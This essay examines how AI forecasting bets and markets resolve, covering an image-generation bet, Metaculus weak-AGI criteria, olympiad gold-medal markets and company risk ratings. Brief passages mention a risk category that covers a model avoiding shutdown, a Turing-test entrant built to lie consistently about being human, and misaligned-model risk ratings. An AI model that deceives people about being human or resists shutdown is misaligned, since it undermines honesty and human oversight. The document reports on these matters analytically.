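On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander scored it five out of five, with every picture right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the basketball red "because of the overall yellow tint". He was appealing to colour constancy, the tendency to see an object's colour as stable when the light changes. A white shirt still looks white under a yellow lamp, and a ball that is orange on the screen can likewise count as red in yellowish light.

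| Prompt | Imagen (Alexander) | Imagen (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3 (Alexander) | GPT-4o (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama with bell | Yes | Split 5–5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox in lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

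Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten were stricter than Gwern. One called the ball "obviously orange". Another accepted the ball but rejected the stained glass, because the dark lines between the panes often didn't join up, as the metal strips in a real window must. A judge who agreed with both objections would still have given GPT-4o three successes. A judge would have had to reject three pictures to change the 2025 result, but accept only one to change the January 2024 result.

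Gwern already leaned toward Alexander's side of the underlying argument, having written in an earlier discussion of DALL-E 2 that its problems "all look soluble to me by pursuing just known techniques". Vitor had accepted Gwern as judge anyway and did not contest the ruling.

### Vitor's complaints

Vitor conceded in 2025, but he was unhappy with how Alexander had behaved. In the comments on the final post, he wrote that Alexander had declared victory in 2022 without contacting him, and that he woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as over. He found it hard to push back without a large audience. He also felt that Alexander had apologised to famous people but never to him, although the 2022 retraction included "Sorry to Vitor and others."

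Vitor also disputed the use of robots in place of humans. Alexander's 2025 post says that the two of them agreed to this, but Vitor replied that they never had and that Alexander had simply done it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that he had "slightly shifted terms to deal with model limitations" without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behaviour and apologised.

The change affected the claim of September 2022 but not who won, because GPT-4o drew people. It was unusually direct criteria drift, since one of the two bettors changed the terms in his own favour. An author who resolves his own Manifold market can at least promise not to bet in it, as SneakySly did.

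Vitor thought he had been too pessimistic about the models, "but not by a lot", and that he would have won if the limit had been two years. The scores support this, since DALL-E 3 was still one prompt short in January 2024, five months before a two-year deadline. Alexander had first expected a fix within months, so neither was especially accurate about timing.

### Whether five prompts test composition

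In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but disputed the conclusion Alexander drew from it. He argued that success on a few prompts doesn't establish a general ability. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

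The small number of prompts is a weakness. If the five were a random sample of prompts of similar difficulty, a model that could handle only 55% of such prompts would still pass all five about 5% of the time. A model that could handle half would win the bet half the time.

In 2022 Alexander was careful to say that he did not want to claim Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality", only that its results were some evidence that ordinary progress would be enough. When Marcus objected, Alexander stood by "some evidence" in *Open Thread 242* and accepted that Marcus had made useful points about how sure to be after five examples. However, he opened the 2025 post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". The criteria were the same as in 2022, but the headline claim was much stronger.

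Marcus also raised data contamination, the possibility that a model does well on a test because it was trained on it. The prompts had been public for three years, and a developer could have deliberately trained a model on them. Alexander answered that GPT-4o did equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty. One sceptical commenter had suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the result "soundly convincing". Another reply in the comments was that contamination was unlikely because no human had made pictures for the bet. In fact, Surge AI had published its raters' own drawings of the farmer in 2022, but a few drawings of one scene could hardly explain success on all five prompts.

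The new prompts are a good answer to the charge of contamination, but not to Marcus's examples, which were harder. Alexander thought he had already dealt with those. His post includes one of his own failed attempts, a crowded picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, and admitted he couldn't prove the comparison was right.

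Marcus offered a different bet, predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had proposed a similar bet about GPT-4 in 2022. Alexander turned that one down in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected Marcus to find plenty of failures. Alexander had claimed only that certain minor problems with DALL-E would soon go away.

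Each man's preferred test favours his side. Alexander needed one good picture in ten on three prompts that everyone knew in advance, while Marcus would need only some failures on any prompts he invented. A model that drew 95% of people's requests correctly could satisfy both criteria, and neither bet would measure that success rate.

One commenter suggested that Gwern or someone else should also have written new prompts of similar complexity for the final test. That would have largely removed the worry about contamination, and a few dozen prompts would have given a usable success rate. But forecasters could not have seen the prompts before betting, so they would have had to trust the writer to keep the difficulty the same.

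## The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a person. Alexander and Vitor could settle a bet about one ability with five pictures, but someone writing a question about AGI has to pick several tests and hope that together they represent the abilities left untested. One popular attempt is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which has about 1,800 forecasters.

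A Metaculus member called Anthony opened the question in January 2020. An early version of the rules, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns called a Winograd schema challenge
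- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The rules describe all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, although about three-quarters of students fall short of the SAT score.

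A public demonstration resolves the question, and so does a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. If people disagree about a system, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Metaculus now advises against this arrangement. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. If the panel voted in 2028 that a model first described in 2026 had qualified, the answer would be the 2026 date.

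### A Turing test without a contest

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge can bring up any subject, so the test seems to cover a wide range of abilities. The Loebner Prize ran such tests from the early 1990s and gave a bronze medal each year to the most humanlike program. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains that to win silver, a program had to convince judges that the human was the AI. No program ever won silver, and the last contest took place in 2019.

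Two years later, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on Metaculus. Its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031. In March 2025 it resolved as Ambiguous, probably because the contest no longer existed. Since a defunct prize will never award a medal, a strict resolver might have chosen the last option on the scale, "after 2100", to which the forecasters had given a 0.5% probability.

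Anthony's question remained valid after the contest ended because it only requires a test "of the type" that would win. But no organisation now chooses the judges, runs the conversations and announces a winner, so somebody has to decide which experiments are similar enough to the contest.

The obvious candidate is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI model, then said which was the person. When the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, they chose the model 73% of the time, so they were right less often than if they had guessed at random. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a harder Turing test, took this as a sign that the participants were poor judges.

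This result comes close to meeting a literal reading of the silver-medal standard, because most participants took the human for the AI. However, Metaculus administrators have said they interpret the standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They pointed to transcripts of old Loebner contests, in which judges asked the chatbots Winograd questions. A five-minute test with ordinary participants probably doesn't qualify under that reading. The clarification is a case of criteria drift that made the question harder.

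*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge can look for weaknesses. Commercial chatbots are easy to identify because they refuse some requests, such as for instructions for making a chemical weapon, in a recognisable style. Passing might require a developer to build a special version that drops this behaviour and lies consistently about being human. One Manifold trader predicted that nobody would ever train an AI to lie to that extent. If so, the test could remain unmet however capable the models become.

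### Pronouns and exam pages

"The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" is a typical Winograd sentence. "It" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar alone doesn't settle the meaning, so researchers hoped a machine would need common sense to work it out.

In February 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick posted that AI had already met three of the four criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT.

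Mollick's choice of GPT-3 is doubtful. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored about 78% on WinoGrande, the example test in Anthony's rules. In 2023, it reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4. Other models have since passed 90%, so a resolver could reasonably count the criterion as met. A sceptic could still suspect data contamination, since the test sentences have been online for years.

The SAT criterion has changed more. A score of 600 out of 800 was at the 75th percentile in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. But the early rules also required the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams, so that the system would have to work out the answers instead of remembering similar ones. Training data taken from much of the web probably includes far more than ten, and developers rarely disclose enough for anyone to check.

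By 2026 the rules no longer included that clause. Most leading models would pass easily without it, while hardly any could have been shown to pass with it in place. This was also criteria drift, but it made the question easier.

### Practising Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 video game in which the player guides an explorer through a pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls. In the 2010s, researchers taught programs to play Atari games by trial and error, using the score as feedback. This method works badly on Montezuma's Revenge because the player needs a long series of correct moves to score any points. The game therefore tests whether a system can explore and plan with very little feedback.

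In 2018, before Anthony wrote the question, OpenAI published a method that rewards a program for reaching unfamiliar screens, and some runs explored all 24 rooms. The program couldn't answer SAT questions, and its training took about two billion frames of the game. At 60 frames a second, that is roughly 9,300 hours of play, or 93 times the limit in Anthony's rules.

A modern model has a different advantage, since its training data probably includes guides to the game. The rules limit how long the system can play but don't restrict the text it trains on, and they don't specify whether videos of other people playing count towards the 100 hours.

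Whether success at a longer game would count also depends on such details. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four AI agents worked together to defeat the dragon at the end of Minecraft. In 27 hours and 14 minutes, they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. This took far more planning than exploring 24 rooms, but it would fail a rule like Anthony's because the agents controlled their players through a programming library instead of the screen and standard controls. The practice limit would also be arguable, because the run lasted 27 hours by the clock but added up to about 109 hours of play across the four players.

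ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test of what the Atari game was supposed to measure. It puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. This is good evidence that a current model can learn a new game quickly, but it wouldn't satisfy the question's rules, which name a different game.

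Forecasters may not have considered the game the main obstacle either. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of learning, 1/200 of the time Anthony's question allows. In November 2025, its forecasters estimated 29 April 2026, almost 18 months earlier than the date forecasters had recently given for weakly general AI. Only 62 people had answered the narrower question, so the gap may only reflect disagreement between the two groups.

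According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, Mollick thought only the Atari game was left and said "the labs could do the funniest thing right now". A lab could presumably train a model to play the 1984 game and announce weak AGI.

### What counts as one system

Such a lab would also need a "unified" system. Under the rules, the system should be able, for example, to talk through its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. A collection of specialised programs joined together just to meet the criteria does not count. Without this requirement, someone could have put a chatbot and an Atari program behind the same menu and claimed success.

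Mollick's list doesn't meet this requirement because it credits three different models. The AGI Society makes a similar point about OpenAI, whose work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics came from an internal model more capable than Astra. It notes that a single system may not be able to do everything that several can do between them.

However, a developer could satisfy the question's wording with little effort. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* gives the example of someone fine-tuning GPT-5 (training it further) on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. One network would then do all the required tasks and could also explain itself. But fine-tuning on one task probably makes a network worse at dissimilar ones, so the model that resolved the question might be less general than the original GPT-5.

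A chatbot that writes a separate program to play the game is harder to classify. The chatbot could describe the strategy and report progress, but the program would be playing the game. Anthony's panel could call the program a specialised subsystem or a tool the chatbot had made for itself.

Anthony's question requires a system to pass four tests and also count as unified. If a panel had a 90% chance of accepting a system on each of these five requirements, and the judgements were independent, the chance that it met all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

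This is why the details may now matter more than general ability. A trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market based on the Metaculus question, gave the game and the "unified system" requirement as reasons for betting no. Even if a model were much better than a typical graduate at mathematics, programming and writing, the question would remain open until someone had tested that same model on an old video game and in a long interview.

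### Other definitions of general AI

Metaculus has a stricter companion question on when the first "general" AI system will arrive. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. It must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems. Because it must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car, an AI that could do every office job but couldn't handle small parts would not qualify.

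The companion question also gives its author more power. A panel of the author and two experts can resolve it by vote, even without a demonstration or a developer's announcement, whereas the panel on Anthony's question votes only if people disagree about a system.

Some people consider even this too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether it would be absurd to call the winning system AGI. The market's author will decide, considering whether fundamental limits would stop the system from, for instance, running a company. In April 2026 the market stood at 76%, but it had only seven traders.

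Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, came to think an earlier definition of AGI was out of date and wrote a new question that depends entirely on a Turing test. The test must last at least two hours, and the judges and the human participants must all be experts on current AI and its failures. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

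This requirement is more lenient than it sounds. With five human participants, ranking above 20% of them means ranking above one person. If judges couldn't tell the AI from the humans, each would have a one in six chance of ranking it last, so on average 83% of judges would rank it above at least one human. The AI needs only 50% to do so, which means it can pass even if the other half correctly rank it as the least human of the six.

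The market *AGI When?* models its criteria on Barnett's and on those of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. It resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality test. Barnett's question requires a published result, but this market could in principle resolve without a test. One trader asked how anyone could know that existing AI wouldn't already pass. Others expected no test before 2029 and thought that Kurzweil or Kapor might concede first.

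The traders also disagreed about whether an AI should fail if judges recognise it because it is too clever. One recalled a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet by claiming victory on those grounds, but rejected it because Kapor had argued that precisely imitating a human would be very hard. On that view, a machine could be more intelligent than everyone in the room and still rightly fail. A pass would therefore be a convincing demonstration of general intelligence, but the lack of one is poor evidence that general intelligence has not arrived.

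### How the forecast dates moved

The latest available community prediction for weakly general AI is 3 September 2027. Metaculus displayed it sometime between May and October 2026, when both its questions were still open.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | – |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
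| Between May and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In February 2025, when the Metaculus question had 1,591 forecasters, the median date for weakly general AI was still in 2026. Between June and October of that year, the median moved more than eight months later in less than five months. Some movement is natural, because each month without a qualifying system rules out some early dates. But the median moved by more than the time that had passed, which suggests that forecasters became more pessimistic, either about AI or about this particular set of tests. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Mollick, citing the researcher Stefan Schubert, noted that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT.

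The later figures make pessimism about AI a less likely explanation. After October 2025, the forecast date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved only six weeks earlier. The date for weakly general AI was nearer and had less room to move, but it could easily have fallen to early 2027. Perhaps many forecasters were estimating how long it would take someone to run the remaining tests and get the result accepted.

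Forecasters also gave a wide range of dates, with a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance of one after 1 November 2029. The early dates remain possible after they have passed, because a later vote could select a system that was already public.

A third Metaculus question asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. Its median was 28.1 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, about ten months before the date for "general" AI. That date is approximate because it combines medians from different groups of forecasters, and only 357 forecasters answered this question. Still, the order makes some sense if a system can be superintelligent without being able to assemble a model car, which the "general" AI question requires.

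### Old tests and moving goalposts

People who defend fixed tests can cite the AGI claims made in September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society says neither man named a definition or a test. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

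In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester said Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop one definition of AGI and then turned to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester considers some of those tasks closer to superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage had specified that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

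Anthony's question depends on four specific tests. Brockman's belief doesn't resolve it, because he didn't say that Astra could pass them, and a critic can't add a fifth test after a model has passed all four. The rules can still change, which weakens this protection. The training-data clause disappeared, and administrators made the Turing test stricter. But these were changes to particular rules, so forecasters could at least argue about them.

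Fixed tests are a poor guide to general ability if a system can pass them without having it. In 2020 it was reasonable to expect that a machine able to chat convincingly, do exam maths and learn a difficult game could do much else, as is usually true of people. But a model trained for the question's four tasks, all of which are short, might not have that wider ability. It could resolve the question while still being unable to finish a week's work in an office, and forecasters who had expected AGI later would be penalised because of a narrow achievement.

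AI could also become generally capable without passing the question's tests. Companies now compete on software engineering and scientific research, and they gain little from entering a model in a defunct chatbot contest or teaching it to play Montezuma's Revenge. If AI can do most intellectual work before anyone runs these tests, the question will give a date for AGI that is years too late. The retrospective vote could correct this only if the panel would accept a system it had not seen pass every test.

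Separate questions on the four tests would have been more informative. The Winograd and SAT questions could have resolved years ago, and forecasters could have compared their predictions with the results while the other two remained open. Each question would still have needed a rule for what happens if its test is discontinued. This problem arose for the five people who forecast the Loebner medal.

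## Questions settled by what AI developers report

Anthony's question on weakly general AI can resolve if the developers credibly state that their system could pass the question's tests, and SneakySly's hallucination market can resolve if OpenAI claims a 99% reduction in hallucinations. Both allow developer-reported resolution, in which the outcome depends on a company's statement about its own system.

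Some company statements are easier to check than others. A company that says its model has solved a mathematical problem can publish the proof for any trained reader to check. The evidence for a claim that a model is too weak to help someone make a biological weapon comes from tests that outsiders rarely see. Forecasters have bet on both kinds of statement.

### Two gold-medal scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points. In 2025, a score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal.

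On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an unreleased model had scored exactly 35 by solving five problems within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. According to Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, and all three had to agree before a score became final.

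Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems, but IMO coordinators had graded its proofs. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the company's head, said it had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify all AI results first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked his company only to wait for the award ceremony, which it did. He added that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, but had never offered it an official way to submit proofs in ordinary prose.

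Official grading did not establish how the AI models produced their answers. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used and whether people helped. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl adds that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, as if a group of students had worked separately and handed in only their best answer. Google DeepMind also gave its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about the olympiad.

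Both companies published their proofs, so mathematicians could check the scores, but everyone had to rely on each company's account of the conditions under which its model produced its proofs.

### A market that waited for one of two people

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will advance. They looked for a prediction on which their views would differ and found one about the olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

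In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) proposed settling the bet in "epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky's probability for a gold medal was 16% and Christiano's was 8%, so Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If four years passed without a gold medal, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

A user called Austin turned this into a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its roughly 2,900 traders had to predict both how well an AI would do and what Christiano and Yudkowsky would accept, and the two men had worded their conditions differently. Christiano required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". He thought it would be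 foolish to count a real achievement as a no only because the AI hadn't been publicly released.

Early in 2025, the trader AdamK argued that a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems should count if the model had never seen them. Another trader, EricNeyman, disagreed because the model would have been newer than the contest. Christiano then said he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad. Few markets have a judge who answers such a question before the event.

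Austin had promised to accept either man's word even if the other disagreed, which made a yes more likely in a borderline case. If each man independently had a 60% chance of accepting a borderline result, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

When OpenAI announced its score, the market price rose to 93%, although a commenter under Christiano's post thought the announcement did not yet meet the bet's standards. The market later resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation, which was particularly good evidence because he was conceding a point to Yudkowsky.

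Christiano's other prediction, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, did better. Neither company's model solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, so the medals revealed little about progress. Christiano had worried about this in 2022, writing that an AI's chance of a medal would depend heavily on whether that year's problems suited machines.

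Manifold also offered a sweepstakes version, which it apparently cancelled in December 2024. A trader who asked why it closed was told that the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market". Traders continued to bet mana under the same criteria.

### How other markets handled the same scores

In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a market with 16 traders, the author resolved the mathematics answer to yes within days. The criteria require the AI to "win Gold in that particular Olympiad Competition". Strictly speaking, no AI did, because the models were not contestants and the medals went to students. The author took the phrase to mean a score good enough for gold, as most people probably would.

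The same author resolved the informatics answer to yes, apparently because OpenAI reported in a paper that its o3 model had achieved gold at the 2024 informatics olympiad. OpenAI was reporting on its own model's performance in a past contest, and Christiano had ruled out past contests for mathematics. Other answers on the list were harder to interpret. One trader pointed out that experiments account for 20 of the 50 points in the physics olympiad, which the author had assumed did not include them.

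Another Manifold user, Lovre, asked in *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) whether members of the public could get a gold-medal score from an AI once the problems were online. Lovre counted a model as "publicly accessible" if people outside the developer had been able to run it, so outside safety testers would count.

That market resolved no on 29 July. Neither company's gold-medal model was available to outsiders. Riehl reports that MathArena, an independent testing project, evaluated five models that were available, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and none produced a completely correct solution.

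One trader objected, citing a new paper, and asked Lovre to wait while people tried cleverer prompts on the older models. Lovre answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. By then anyone could look up the solutions, and a prompt that included them would "work" on any model. Lovre offered yes bettors a refund of twice what they would have won, provided that one of the new prompts also got gold, or close to it, on the 2026 problems with the same models. Google DeepMind's model had received hints too, but its developers had not seen the solutions when they wrote the hints.

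Polymarket had by far the most money at stake, about $1 million from 929 traders. Under the first part of its rules, the question resolves yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" in the olympiad by the end of 2025. The rules then name two outside prizes for AI mathematics, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, as the deciding source, with a yes if either one shows that an AI has won.

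OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's results did not meet the terms of the Grand Challenge, which requires developers to open-source their AI before the first day of the olympiad and uses problems and proofs written in Lean. Both companies had used unreleased models that wrote ordinary prose. According to Struct, a site that tracks trading on Polymarket, the last yes contracts sold for about a tenth of a cent, so traders considered a no practically certain.

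This was foreseeable from the prices. Before the contest, a trader commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noted that real-money markets stood at about 30% and Manifold at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets were about an open-source AI. A journalist who quoted both figures as estimates of AI's mathematical ability would have been comparing answers to different questions.

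| Market | What a yes required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Christiano and Yudkowsky | Acknowledgement by either man | Yes |
| Manifold, list of olympiads | The author's judgement that an AI had won gold | Yes |
| Manifold, public access | A gold-medal score by an AI that outsiders could run | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | A winner of either outside prize | Last traded at about 0.1¢ for yes |
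| Polymarket, 2026 | The same | Open until 31 December 2026 |

### The same rules in 2026

In November 2025, Polymarket opened a market on the next olympiad and named the same two prizes as its source. By June 2026, "yes" shares were trading at 82 cents, according to Struct. That was a reasonable price for the chance that an AI would do well enough for gold.

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, then reported perfect scores on the July problems. After that, the chance of yes on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* was only 15% to 22%.

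The most likely explanation is that many traders had been betting on the headline and read the rules only when perfect scores failed to settle the market. They could have learned this from the 2025 market, which had identical wording and whose yes contracts had become almost worthless. The market was also tiny, with about $6,000 traded by June and $10,000 later, so a few careless traders could have kept the price high. Anyone who followed only the price would have concluded that AI had become much worse at mathematics that summer, when it had in fact achieved its best result.

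### Forecasting OpenAI's risk levels

An olympiad problem has a marking scheme that the company did not write. Companies write their own schemes for judging whether a model is dangerous. In 2023 OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. It covered four areas:

- cybersecurity, or how much a model helps people break into computer systems
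- CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do
- model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to improve itself or avoid being shut down

OpenAI rated each area low, medium, high or critical. The forecasting questions used its "pre-mitigation" scores, which describe a model before the company adds safeguards. A model would be rated high on CBRN if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known one.

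*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, that asked 421 people whether these levels would rise by the end of 2025. Each question began "Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI", so the answer depended on what OpenAI reported. About ten forecasters answered each of the same questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*.

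| Risk area | Level required | Survey median | Metaculus, early 2025 | Survey outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | 85% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Already resolved yes | Yes |
| CBRN | High | 30% | 25% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | 52% | Not applicable |

The cybersecurity and autonomy questions were easy to resolve because nobody had to decide whether OpenAI's ratings were right. Within months, OpenAI gave its Deep Research system a medium rating for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model a medium rating for autonomy.

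In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk by other means, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. The organisers annulled the persuasion question, although OpenAI's models were as persuasive after the change as before it. This was source drift caused by the company whose behaviour people were forecasting.

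In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework no longer had a CBRN category. OpenAI's newest models at the time, o3 and o4-mini, were below the high threshold for biological and chemical risks, though the company had recently described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

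By the end of the year, the organisers had resolved the question as yes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies GPT-5.2 as a model that seems to have met the original definition. The yes is defensible because the old threshold included help for novices, which OpenAI said it was watching for. A strict resolver could object that OpenAI never gave any model a high score on "CBRN", the category named in the question. The choice mattered to forecasters because a 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 if the answer is yes, and no score if the organisers annul the question.

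### What a forecast of a rating measures

Before OpenAI reports a high rating, a model must produce certain results on OpenAI's tests, and the company must decide that those results meet its definition. A forecaster therefore has to combine a belief about the model with beliefs about the company:

P(high rating) = P(dangerous) × P(high rating if dangerous) + P(not dangerous) × P(high rating if not)

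Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model will be able to help novices make a weapon. She expects OpenAI to be reluctant to admit this, so she gives a 55% chance of a high rating if the model is dangerous and 5% if it isn't. Her forecast for a high rating is 0.275 + 0.025 = 30%. A second forecaster thinks there is only a 20% chance that the model will be dangerous, but he expects OpenAI to be cautious, so he gives a 90% chance of a high rating if the model is dangerous and 15% if it isn't. His forecast is 0.18 + 0.12, which is also 30%.

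Both forecasts match the survey's median for CBRN, but she considers the danger two and a half times as likely as he does. A yes resolution would not show which of them was right, because a company may assign a high rating as a precaution when its tests cannot rule the danger out.

Several respondents explained their forecasts by saying that they expected OpenAI to underreport rising risks. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated OpenAI's incentive to do so. Many respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%. This suggests that companies were fairly willing to publish alarming results in 2025, though it doesn't show how many they withheld.

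Epoch AI considers a mistake about the technology more important. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, which was probably true, but they underestimated how much a model could help a novice with a known one. Epoch AI summarises this as forecasters underestimating "CBRN risks", although the survey asked only what rating OpenAI would report. The shorthand is natural, but it turns a forecast about a company's report into a claim about how dangerous AI is.

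A question can instead define the property without mentioning any company's rating. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She meant that if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This definition describes the capability well, but no company will fire its technical staff to test it, so a resolver would probably end up asking the company for its own estimate.

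### Outside checks on company reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone who had forecast in the spring that a model would cross "Anthropic's threshold" would have needed to know whether the old or the updated version counted.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still support the earlier rating, so a question on whether the rating would rise in 2026 would have resolved yes on a judgement that Anthropic itself considered close.

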